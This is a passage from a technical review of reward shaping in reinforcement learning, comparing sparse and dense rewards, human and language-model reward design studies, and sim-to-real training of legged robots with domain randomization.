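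The dense reward might fall short because its formula relies on the network's estimate of where the block is. If that estimate is off by 5 centimetres, the agent earns 1 per step for hovering in the wrong place and only 0.54 for being at the block. The sparse reward depends on touching the block, so it does not contain this error, but an agent trained on it alone may rarely touch the block. Starting with the dense reward brings the agent close enough for the sparse reward to correct the remaining error. The combination also did best on the harder task of lifting the block. With the camera in its original position, the success rates were 60 percent with the sparse reward, 65 percent with the dense reward and 99 percent with both.

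### From unstable training to poor generalization

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, recommend the opposite order, with a sparse reward first and a dense reward later. They compare the sparse stage to a toddler's free exploration. One of their experiments uses a simulated arm with six joints that has to reach a random target. The table gives the best result for each order of rewards, along with a measure called sharpness.

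| Reward during training | Score | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Dense | 64.23 | 0.67 |
| Sparse, then dense | 94.15 | 0.61 |
| Dense, then sparse | 0.00 | 0.47 to 0.56 |

Switching from dense to sparse rewards failed completely for Park and colleagues, although it worked very well for Luo and colleagues. The timing of the switch may explain the difference. Park and colleagues switched after 1,000 to 3,000 of 25,000 episodes, possibly before the arm could reach the target often enough to learn from a sparse reward.

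Park and colleagues also argue that training on a dense reward alone gives policies that generalize poorly. In a maze designed to resemble a playroom, the agents' mix of actions (going straight, turning left and turning right) kept changing even after training seemed to have converged. They write that this instability "indicates a vulnerability to environmental changes". This is close to the claim that shaping produces brittle policies, but the inference is weak. A change in a policy during training doesn't show how the policy would behave in a different maze, either before or after the change. Equally good policies may also turn left and right in different proportions.

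Their second argument uses sharpness, which measures how much a network's loss can rise when its weights change slightly. Some researchers expect networks with low sharpness to generalize better. But on the robot arm, the sparse-reward policy that never succeeded had the lowest sharpness. Park and colleagues acknowledge this case and suggest that the network had received hardly any useful updates. In a simulated moon landing, the sparse-then-dense agents had an average sharpness of 7 to 1,232, depending on when they switched rewards, compared with about 9 for agents trained on the dense reward alone.

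The researchers tested generalization directly in another maze with three possible goals. They trained the agents on two of the goals, then tested them on all three without further training. Once an agent was near the goal, the dense reward added 0.001 for each step closer and took this back if the agent moved away, so it was close to potential-based.

| Goal | Sparse | Dense | Sparse, then dense (best timing) |
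|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.94 | 67.32 | 81.90 |
| 1 | 57.82 | 69.46 | 77.16 |
| 2 | 57.26 | 57.54 | 63.60 |

Agents trained only on the dense reward did at least as well on each goal that was new to them as agents trained only on the sparse reward. Combining the rewards helped, which supports the value of early exploration, but the table provides no evidence that a dense reward harms generalization more than a sparse one.

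In another test, agents had to find an object in a room with unfamiliar wall textures, and those trained with sparse rewards first and dense rewards second again did best. Park and colleagues describe their shaping as potential-based throughout, but the dense reward here was a flat bonus of 5 for getting near the object, compared with 10 for reaching it.

### Density, measures of progress and training conditions

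Reward density alone explains little of the difference between shaped and sparse rewards. It hardly affected the final results on Reacher when episodes had the same length, and denser rewards often help. For example, in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025), an existing algorithm did much worse than the paper's new method on two simulated robot-arm tasks with a sparse reward. Training the existing algorithm with the negative distance to the target as a dense reward made the gap 3.6 times smaller, even though the researchers still scored it in the original environments.

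However, *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) shows that making a task's rewards denser can lower the success rate. It also finds that the learned policy depends strongly on the delay between completing a subtask and receiving the reward for it.

A wrong measure of progress better explains many of the failures. Straight-line distance to the goal is misleading when a wall is in the way, a shifted camera puts the highest reward in the wrong place, and a language model may reward an agent that has followed only half of an instruction. These faults can affect an agent from the start of training. They result from a change in the environment only if the measure was accurate before the change, as when someone builds a wall in a room that used to be open.

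Training conditions can matter as much as the reward. Co-Reyes and colleagues kept the same sparse reward and varied the training conditions. Agents that trained without resets in surroundings that stayed still solved none of the test tasks. When other things in the environment moved or appeared at random during training, success rose to 70 percent, and adding resets raised it to 95 percent. Too much random change made the results worse. The uneven ground in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment and the frequent fresh starts in Vasan and colleagues' may also have helped by giving the agents more varied practice.

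The frozen-policy comparisons by Pan and colleagues and by Park and colleagues come closest to testing whether shaping makes policies brittle, and in both, dense rewards did at least as well as sparse ones. However, the two groups changed camera angles, starting positions and goals, while Fu and colleagues originally warned about changes in dynamics.

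## Studies of how people and language models design rewards

Designers usually write a shaped reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers, rather than deriving the reward from a theorem. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92 percent reported using trial and error. This process tests a reward only with the algorithm and environments the designer uses, so it could easily produce rewards that fail elsewhere.

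### A task with four numbers to choose

Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's goal is to be not hungry for as many of them as possible. It can move, eat or drink. Eating removes hunger for one step, but it works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty. At each step, the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again, and it must then return to the water to drink.

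A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when it is only hungry, c when it is only thirsty, and d when it is neither. The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can shape this reward, for example by making b higher than a, so that the agent is rewarded for drinking before it has found the food.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

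Booth and colleagues suspected that designing rewards by trial and error overfits them, so that a reward works better than an alternative in the learning contexts it was tuned for but worse across a wider range. To see how common this is, they trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also tested 107 rewards written by people, using Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

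| Rewards | What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C to DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | A2C to Q-learning | −0.08 |
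| 107 | DDQN to Q-learning | −0.06 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.04 means that two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order 52 percent of the time. At 0.12 they do so 56 percent of the time, which is still close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

Some rewards performed very differently when the discount factor changed. Across 1,000 further trials, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. This may be because a reward of −1 on nearly every step adds up to about −100 at 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8, so a learner whose estimates start near zero has to change them much more at 0.99.

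The correlations probably make the problem look slightly worse than it is, because with ten agents per reward, even two rankings under the same settings would differ by chance. The best rewards were also steadier than the rest. The top reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In longer retests, it did at least as well at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that had ranked first there, though it fell well behind at the higher learning rate. This reward is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, subtracting the constant cannot change which policy is best. The unmodified metric was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

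### Thirty experts and two layouts

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. More than half were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each participant chose the four reward values, an algorithm and its settings. They trained at least three agents and submitted the best combination. The food and water moved to new corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every placement.

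To judge the rewards separately from the learning algorithms, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83 percent) gave a policy that was just as good. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 (47 percent) did. At least 11 rewards therefore worked in one layout and failed in the other, even with almost perfect learning. This is good evidence that hand-written rewards can be brittle. It also amounts to a retraining test of hand-written shaping, which Fu and colleagues' experiments did not include.

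One of those 11 rewards was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], from a participant labelled P23. It pays 0.5 whenever the agent is hungry but not thirsty, so an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 at every step. Whether a trip to the food is worth more depends on the distance:

- Walking to the food costs nothing, because the agent still earns 0.5 per step until it becomes thirsty.
- At the food, the agent eats for ten steps on average before thirst returns. It earns 1 instead of 0.5 on nine of these steps and 0.5 on the last, a gain of 4.5.
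- Walking back hungry and thirsty pays −0.05 per step, which is 0.55 less than drinking.

On P23's 4-by-4 grid, the food and water were 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. The walk back therefore reduces the total reward by 1.65 in the near layout and 4.95 in the far one, and the reward from eating outweighs this loss only in the near layout. The agent may also become thirsty on the way and have to turn back. Including these failed trips, fetching food earns an average of about 0.62 per step in the near layout and 0.39 in the far one, compared with 0.5 for drinking. An agent that optimises this reward therefore never eats in the far layout, with or without discounting at 0.99.

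A milder bonus would have avoided the problem. The 2009 study that introduced the task found that [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] worked best in a version without episodes. This reward also favours drinking over staying thirsty, but an agent that stays at the water loses 0.01 per step, so it has a reason to leave.

A potential-based bonus would also have worked. It would reward the agent for quenching its thirst and take the reward back when thirst returned. But such a bonus depends on the change from one state to the next, which four fixed numbers cannot express. Because the participants had no way to write this safe form of shaping, their failures are not evidence against it.

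Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout. They retrained agents on all the rewards each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a submission as overfit if another of that person's rewards clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. By this test, 15 of the 22 submissions (68 percent) were overfit. Participant P20, for example, tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

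This criterion is easy to meet because each submission could lose under any of three algorithms, and a clear win required only 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or 4 per episode. When the researchers averaged the three algorithms' scores instead, they counted 11 of 24 submissions as overfit.

Participants spent only an hour with an unfamiliar grid world, so the study is a poor guide to how often professionals make these mistakes. A robotics team has more time and can run more tests, though its rewards also have many more terms. The study is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes people make, because the task is small enough to solve almost exactly, which let the researchers trace failures to the reward itself. They did not train policies in one layout and run them without further training in another, so the study examined brittle rewards but did not test whether trained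 policies were brittle.

### Scoring states one at a time

The participants talked aloud as they worked. Most of them (83 percent) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match, and Booth and colleagues traced the invalid rewards mainly to this habit. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The researchers found that the best policy for P25's reward, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], was to drink forever.

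Each of P25's reward values is reasonable as a judgement of a single state. But the agent maximises total reward, so the small reward for drinking adds up, as the bonuses did for the circling cyclist. Knox and Stone had earlier found that non-experts also judge moves one at a time when they train agents with feedback.

Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet P23 submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. Knowing that rewards accumulate is evidently not enough unless the designer also works out the totals for the harder layouts.

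Shaping was also optional in this task, since every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97 percent of the participants shaped their rewards.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published research contains similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars. They judged that at least 13 used shaping, rewarding behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. They studied ten papers in detail, and eight of these used shaping. None of the eight described the shaping separately from the task's own reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy. Eight research teams told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error.

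Rules of thumb like these could fail in unusual conditions because they describe good driving only most of the time. A penalty for changing lanes does little harm on a quiet road, but it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues argue this from examples and did not train cars to test it. One of the reviewed teams reported that shaping made its car keep to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line. The car was driving in the same racing game it had trained in, so this is not a case of brittleness either.

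The reviewers also calculated the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Nine papers gave enough detail for this comparison, and in seven of them the car that crashed would earn more.

A further test finds the probability of success, p, at which setting out and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

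If staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10 and crashing earns -50, the reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted this threshold into kilometres per collision for nine published driving rewards. Even the strictest would have favoured driving at about 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. These rewards undervalue safety even in the environments they were designed for, so they are evidence of bad design in general rather than of a failure to transfer.

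Knox and colleagues recommend writing the task's reward and the shaping reward separately. Designers can then adjust the shaping by trial and error without changing the definition of success. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining one reward to specify the problem and another, treated as a setting of the algorithm, to help the agent learn.

### Searching for rewards with language models

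Researchers have begun to use language models for the trial and error of reward design. In Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions in code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best reward using a summary of the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that puts 14 such methods into a common framework and compares six of them on simulated robot tasks.

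Rewards written by the same language model can vary widely in quality. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the success rates of policies trained on eight different rewards ranged from 0 to 89 percent. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate reward fails, so designers need several runs to find a good one.

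The BIRD researchers tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. These included giving the language model tips on reward engineering, showing it the environment's source code and keeping a large population of candidate rewards. Most choices had no clear benefit. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of each policy that had earned the most of its own training reward
- summarising the feedback to the language model
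- scoring candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

The researchers then added a few simple choices to an existing method. The two resulting methods ranked first and second across 21 tasks, even excluding the tasks used for development.

The searches improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the hand-written reference rewards supplied with each benchmark. On ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers tracked the distance between the two over five rounds of four methods, using EPIC, the distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. The distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed.

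Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would finding different rewards that are just as good. Training a different algorithm on the chosen rewards could distinguish the two explanations, but BIRD used one learning algorithm per benchmark. The question is important because a longer search has more chances to find a reward that suits only one learner. Most of these searches trained 40 policies each, whereas Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four rewards each.

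Policies that scored well did not always behave well. Two of the BIRD researchers rated video clips of each policy for how fully it completed its task and how natural it looked. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The benchmark's own reward is therefore at least partly at fault, not only the language model's. In another task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

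Two raters, both of whom had worked on the study, are too few to measure how people in general would judge subtle behaviour, though they are enough to establish that a humanoid hopping backwards is not walking properly. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so the low-scoring policies looked unnatural too, and it is unclear whether optimising the reward harder made the movement any stranger. The raters saw each policy only in its original environment, so their ratings can't show whether a strange gait would fail on a different floor.

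### Checking a reward against whole runs

Designers can catch some mistakes before they train anything, by comparing how a reward ranks complete runs with how a person ranks them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If the two rankings agree on P pairs of runs and disagree on Q pairs, and there are no ties, the score is

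(P − Q) / (P + Q).

Their example uses the driving rewards given above: 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise earns 4 on average, so this gamble ranks above staying parked under the reward. A person would probably rank them in the opposite order. If the two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

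This score depends on the total reward of each run, so it addresses the habit of judging states one at a time. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the runs being compared start from the same distribution of states and continue indefinitely.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Many of the reward functions came from Booth and colleagues' participants. The practitioners chose correctly 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the scores. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95 percent.

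Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. For each of 15 pairs of runs, all 11 could see the total reward their weights gave each run and which run an expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment score after every change to their weights. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

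The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points. The six also reported a lower workload, although they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The game's default reward gave a success rate of 100 percent, so even the guided designers had room to improve.

Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the weights by maximising a smooth version of the score on 148 of the expert's preferences. Agents trained on the learned rewards landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the guided designers' result.

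Language models also seem to do better when they compare whole runs. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a model to write reward functions directly and compared them with a hidden true reward using the same score. For an insulin task that prioritised the patient's health, the score was 0.16 without a description of the true reward and only 0.21 with a very detailed one.

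In the method they propose, language models first jointly select a few measurable features, such as time spent at a dangerous glucose level. A model then compares pairs of hypothetical runs, each described by its total for each feature, and a program finds weights that fit the model's choices. With the same detailed description, this raised the score to 0.84. The method helped much less in a traffic task that required balancing speed against safe distances, where the score was 0.20, compared with 0.17 for a directly written reward.

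An alignment score reflects only the runs used to compute it. In the near layout of Hungry Thirsty, P23's reward gives more to an agent that fetches food than to one that stays at the water, so it agrees with the task metric there. The mistake appears only when the comparison includes runs from the far layout. To find out whether a reward will still work when the environment changes, a designer has to also include runs from changed environments.

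## Shaped rewards in working robots and language models

Legged robots provide the strongest evidence against the claim that shaping makes policies brittle. Engineers usually train their policies in simulation on a dozen or more hand-weighted reward terms, then freeze them and run them on real machines. Many of these frozen policies still work, even though the real friction, motors and ground all differ from the simulated ones.

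### A four-legged robot with fifteen reward terms

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained controllers for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The policy has to follow commands for speed and turning without a camera, using joint sensors and a motion sensor in the body. The table groups the 15 reward terms by purpose.

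| Purpose | What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Following commands | Match to commanded speed; match to commanded turning rate | 1.0; 0.5 |
| Steady body | Vertical velocity; rolling and pitching; error in body height | −2.0; −0.05; −1.0 |
| Low strain on motors | Joint acceleration; power; torque | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷; −2 × 10⁻⁵; −1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Smooth control | Change in action; change in that change | −0.01 each |
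| Safe contact | Collisions; joints at their limits | −1.0; −2.0 |
| Leg placement | Foot clearance; hip position | −0.05 each |
| Fast running only | Hip symmetry | −1.0 |

None of the penalties is potential-based, since a robot that bounces and returns to its starting posture does not get the lost reward back.

Wu and colleagues simulated 8,192 robots at once on seven kinds of terrain, including stairs up to 25.7 centimetres high and obstacles up to 27.5 centimetres high. They also varied ten physical properties, including the friction coefficient (from 0.5 to 1.5), the payload (by a kilogram either way), motor strength (by 20 percent) and the delay before commands reached the motors (up to 20 milliseconds).

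They then ran the frozen policy on a real Go2. The table compares it with the manufacturer's learned controller and with CTS, the earlier training method theirs builds on.

| Test on the real robot | Wu and colleagues | CTS | Manufacturer's controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden sideways pulls of 80 to 100 newtons | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Smooth tiled stairs, 15.5 cm high | 85 of 85 | 18 of 85 | 85 of 85 |
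| Obstacle 30 cm high | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The obstacle was higher than any in training, and the stairs had a friction coefficient of 0.38, below the simulated range. The robot also completed all its outdoor trials, on surfaces that included sand and ice. A policy trained on a heavily shaped reward can therefore work in conditions that were absent from its training. The reward was not the only factor, though, because the method also used a network that combines several smaller "expert" networks. This network was the main change from CTS, and Wu and colleagues trained both methods in a consistent configuration.

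They also warn that a policy can earn high rewards in training and still fail on hardware because it has overfitted to the simulated robot. To catch such policies early, they run each frozen policy in a second simulator, on terrain of ten difficulty levels and with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. They checked this method on a policy that had done well in training and badly on the real robot. On a normalised scale, the second simulator's estimates of how well the real robot followed commands were off by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.088 for the training simulator. The result does not show whether the policy's reward caused it to fail on the real robot.

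### How domain randomization works

The practice of varying friction, mass and similar properties during training is called domain randomization. It has four steps:

1. The engineer lists properties of the robot and its surroundings and picks a range for each.
2. The simulator draws new values from these ranges, typically at the start of each episode.
3. The policy acts without access to the values, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the average return over all the draws.
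4. The engineer freezes the policy and runs it on the real robot.

Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest return under one set of dynamics, T. Domain randomization looks for the policy that maximises

E[G(π, T)], with T drawn from the chosen ranges.

Suppose a fast gait earns 10 on a floor with good grip but 0 on a slippery floor, where the robot falls. A careful gait earns 8 on both. An agent that trains only on good grip will learn the fast gait. If half the training floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 5 and the careful gait still averages 8, so the agent learns the careful one. The result is the same whether the robot receives the 10 all at once at the finish or in small amounts along the way. Randomizing the training conditions can therefore make a policy more robust whether its reward is sparse or dense.

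A policy with some memory can do better still. Wu and colleagues' policy receives the last five observations, which can indicate how the ground is responding. In the example, a policy that recognised the floor could use the fast gait where grip is good and the careful one elsewhere, for an average of 9.

But randomization cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In the five-cell corridor with its bonus of 0.2 for choosing "down", an agent that trained on both the original and the swapped version, and could tell them apart, would learn to reach the goal in the original and to pace in the swapped version.

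The choice of ranges also affects performance. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tried three sets of ranges on a simulated humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Very wide ranges can teach a policy to be too cautious in normal conditions.

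They also explain that changing a simulated robot's mass or friction has the same effect on its motion as keeping the original model and adding an extra torque at the joints, τ(s; p), which depends on the robot's state s and the sampled properties p. Randomization therefore prepares a policy only for disturbances that some choice of p can produce. If the real joints are springy and the simulator has no setting for springiness, randomizing mass over any range won't prepare the policy for it.

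### Changing the reward or the randomization alone

A reward table cannot show whether a robot succeeded because of its reward or its randomization, but a few experiments change one and hold the other fixed.

Cha and colleagues used a single reward with 21 terms to train policies for a humanoid 180 centimetres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. They trained some policies with standard domain randomization, some with random forces at the joints, and others with a new method in which a small neural network adds torques that depend on the robot's state. The network's weights are random and change every episode, so the disturbances can take forms that the simulator's own settings cannot produce.

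All three methods produced policies that walked on the laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted the robot with heavier feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Every policy trained with standard randomization fell, the random-force policies had mixed results, and every policy trained with the new method stayed up. The reward, with its 21 shaped terms, was the same throughout, so the difference in robustness came from the variation in training.

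In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) varied both the reward and the randomization, using a language model to write the first and then choose the second. They tested the resulting policies on a Unitree Go1, a smaller four-legged robot, which had to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Randomization | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Written without safety instructions | None | 0.00 |
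| Written with safety instructions | None | 1.21 |
| Written with safety instructions | Chosen by people | 1.35 |
| Written with safety instructions | Chosen by the language model from tested ranges | 1.66 on average, 1.83 at best |
| Written with safety instructions | Chosen by the language model without tested ranges | 0.09 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, and the robot walked only with the second. The first reward came from Eureka, whose search tends to favour rewards without penalties for straining the motors or moving unnaturally, because a simulated robot can raise its score by doing either. For the second, the language model followed safety instructions calling for a steady body and smooth movement. It wrote a reward that multiplies five factors, for speed, body height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. For example, a body 10 centimetres too low cuts the whole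 reward by 39 percent. Adding terms to the reward made the policy transfer better here, though Ma and colleagues compared only one reward of each kind.

The reward is the same in the remaining rows. Good randomization raised the speed from 1.21 to as much as 1.83 metres per second, while badly chosen ranges nearly stopped the robot. With those bad ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off. The choice of ranges also affected a robot hand that had to turn a cube. With one reward and 16 sets of ranges, the best policy turned the cube 9.4 radians in 20 seconds, and the average was 4.7.

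*PGTT* (Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) trained simulated Go2 robots with three sets of rewards, keeping the networks, observations, randomization and stair-like training terrain the same. All three sets shared 11 terms, such as penalties for torque and tilting, but differed in how they encouraged the robot to lift its feet. On separate obstacles 2 to 9 centimetres high, the policies' median success rates over five training runs were 84.8, 75.6 and 70.2 percent.

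The best set gives each leg a clock that marks when its foot should be on the ground and when it should swing. The robot gets more reward when the foot's height matches a target curve. The peak of the curve rises by the difference between the highest and lowest ground near the leg, so the robot is rewarded for stepping higher on rougher ground. On stairs with 7-centimetre steps, removing this term lowered the success rate from 83.4 to 75.5 percent. Removing a penalty for touching the ground in mid-swing lowered it only to 82.6 percent.

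The worst-performing set of shaping terms included a bonus for time in the air, the kind of term that seemed to hinder the humanoid in Zhuang and colleagues' parkour experiment. The set also differed in other ways, so the bonus may not explain why it did worst. Ntagkas and colleagues did not test their own term with a fixed step height, which would have shown how much the adjustment for terrain contributed. Their results still show that the choice of shaping terms can change how often a frozen policy succeeds on new obstacles, and that an extra dense term can help. All three sets used heavy shaping, so the experiment does not compare shaping with no shaping.

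They also ran the policy on a real Go2, which climbed stairs and crossed obstacles, though they give no success rate. In preliminary simulations, they trained another four-legged robot, the ANYmal C, without changing any settings, and it learned to walk. In this small test, the hand-written reward still worked when they retrained under different dynamics.

### Rewards that suit one terrain

A working robot's reward can also depend on its environment. Wu and colleagues reduce the penalty for vertical velocity to zero once the robot walks stably, because uneven ground causes vertical movement, and penalizing that movement would disturb learning.

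The steepest stairs in training rise 25.7 centimetres for every 31 centimetres of tread, so a robot moving forward at 1 metre per second also rises at about 0.83 metres per second. The penalty is twice the square of this vertical speed, or about 1.37, while the maximum reward for matching the commanded speed is 1.0. With the penalty at full strength, a robot would therefore score higher on these two terms by standing still. On flat ground, the same penalty discourages bouncing and barely reduces the reward of a robot that walks steadily.

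This reward function is brittle by the retraining test. If someone developed it on flat ground and then used it to train a robot on steep stairs, it would discourage climbing. Fading out the penalty solves the problem, but only because the engineers knew the robot would have to climb.

They made other adjustments of this kind. The target height of the body is 38 centimetres for mixed terrain and 33 for fast running on flat ground, where a lower body is more stable. They also made the reward more tolerant of speed errors on difficult terrain, where the robot could not follow fast commands accurately. In the form that Ntagkas and colleagues use, the reward for matching a speed is

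exp(−(error)² / σ),

where σ sets the tolerance. At σ = 0.25, an error of half a metre per second leaves 37 percent of the reward. At 0.75, the highest value Wu and colleagues allow for obstacles, it would leave 72 percent.

A robot can also stay upright and still do its task badly. In *Loco-Loco-RL*, Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a small humanoid with 17 reward terms and varied joint properties such as friction and maximum torque by 50 percent either way. The real robot walked on moderately rough ground. At larger changes in height, it often slowed down or stepped away, sometimes ignoring its commands. Dowdy and colleagues interpret this as caution the robot learned to avoid falls. Without runs that change the reward or the ranges of the joint properties, it's unclear which produced the caution.

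When a policy fails on hardware, engineers often change the simulation rather than the reward. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid whose ankles were too stiff when it first walked on a real floor, so its developers added random bumps to the simulated ground. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot had serious trouble moving from simulation to reality until the researchers gave the simulator a learned model of the motors. Both cases suggest that training conditions caused at least part of the failure.

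### Designing the whole training environment

DrEureka treats the reward and the randomization as one problem, because a range of friction that a policy trained with one reward can handle may make learning impossible with another reward. After the language model writes a reward, the system trains a first policy without randomization. It then changes one physical property at a time and records the range in which this policy still succeeds. The language model picks narrower ranges within these limits, and the system trains new policies on them. In one example, the first policy succeeded with friction coefficients from 0 to 10, and the language model chose 0.5 to 5.

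Ma and colleagues also used the system to train a robot to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator treats the ball as rigid, but a real one is soft and bouncy. In the laboratory, with a loose strap for support, the real robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it stayed on for more than four minutes and coped with kicks to the ball and with the ball losing air.

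Later systems generate more of the training environment. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, survey work in which language models write programs for robots. They report that a full run of Eurekaverse, which generates training environments, costs about 15 dollars in language-model fees but takes 24 hours on eight graphics processors. They argue that candidate programs have become easy to write, but reliable evidence about what those programs do in the physical world is still hard to get. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reward design by having a language model rewrite the robot's control program after each trial. This removes the delay of training a policy on every candidate reward, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

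Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue in *Position* that shaping the training environment by hand is the main bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to robots. They mean choosing the reward as well as what the policy observes, what its actions control, where episodes start and when they end. Engineers often leave the learning algorithm at its default settings and spend their effort on these choices.

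They tested how much each choice mattered by removing it from three standard simulated tasks. They scored every policy in an environment without shaping, so the scores measure performance on the task and not the training reward. Higher scores are better.

| Change to training | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all choices shaped | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
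| Raw motor torques as actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw simulator state as observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| A single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

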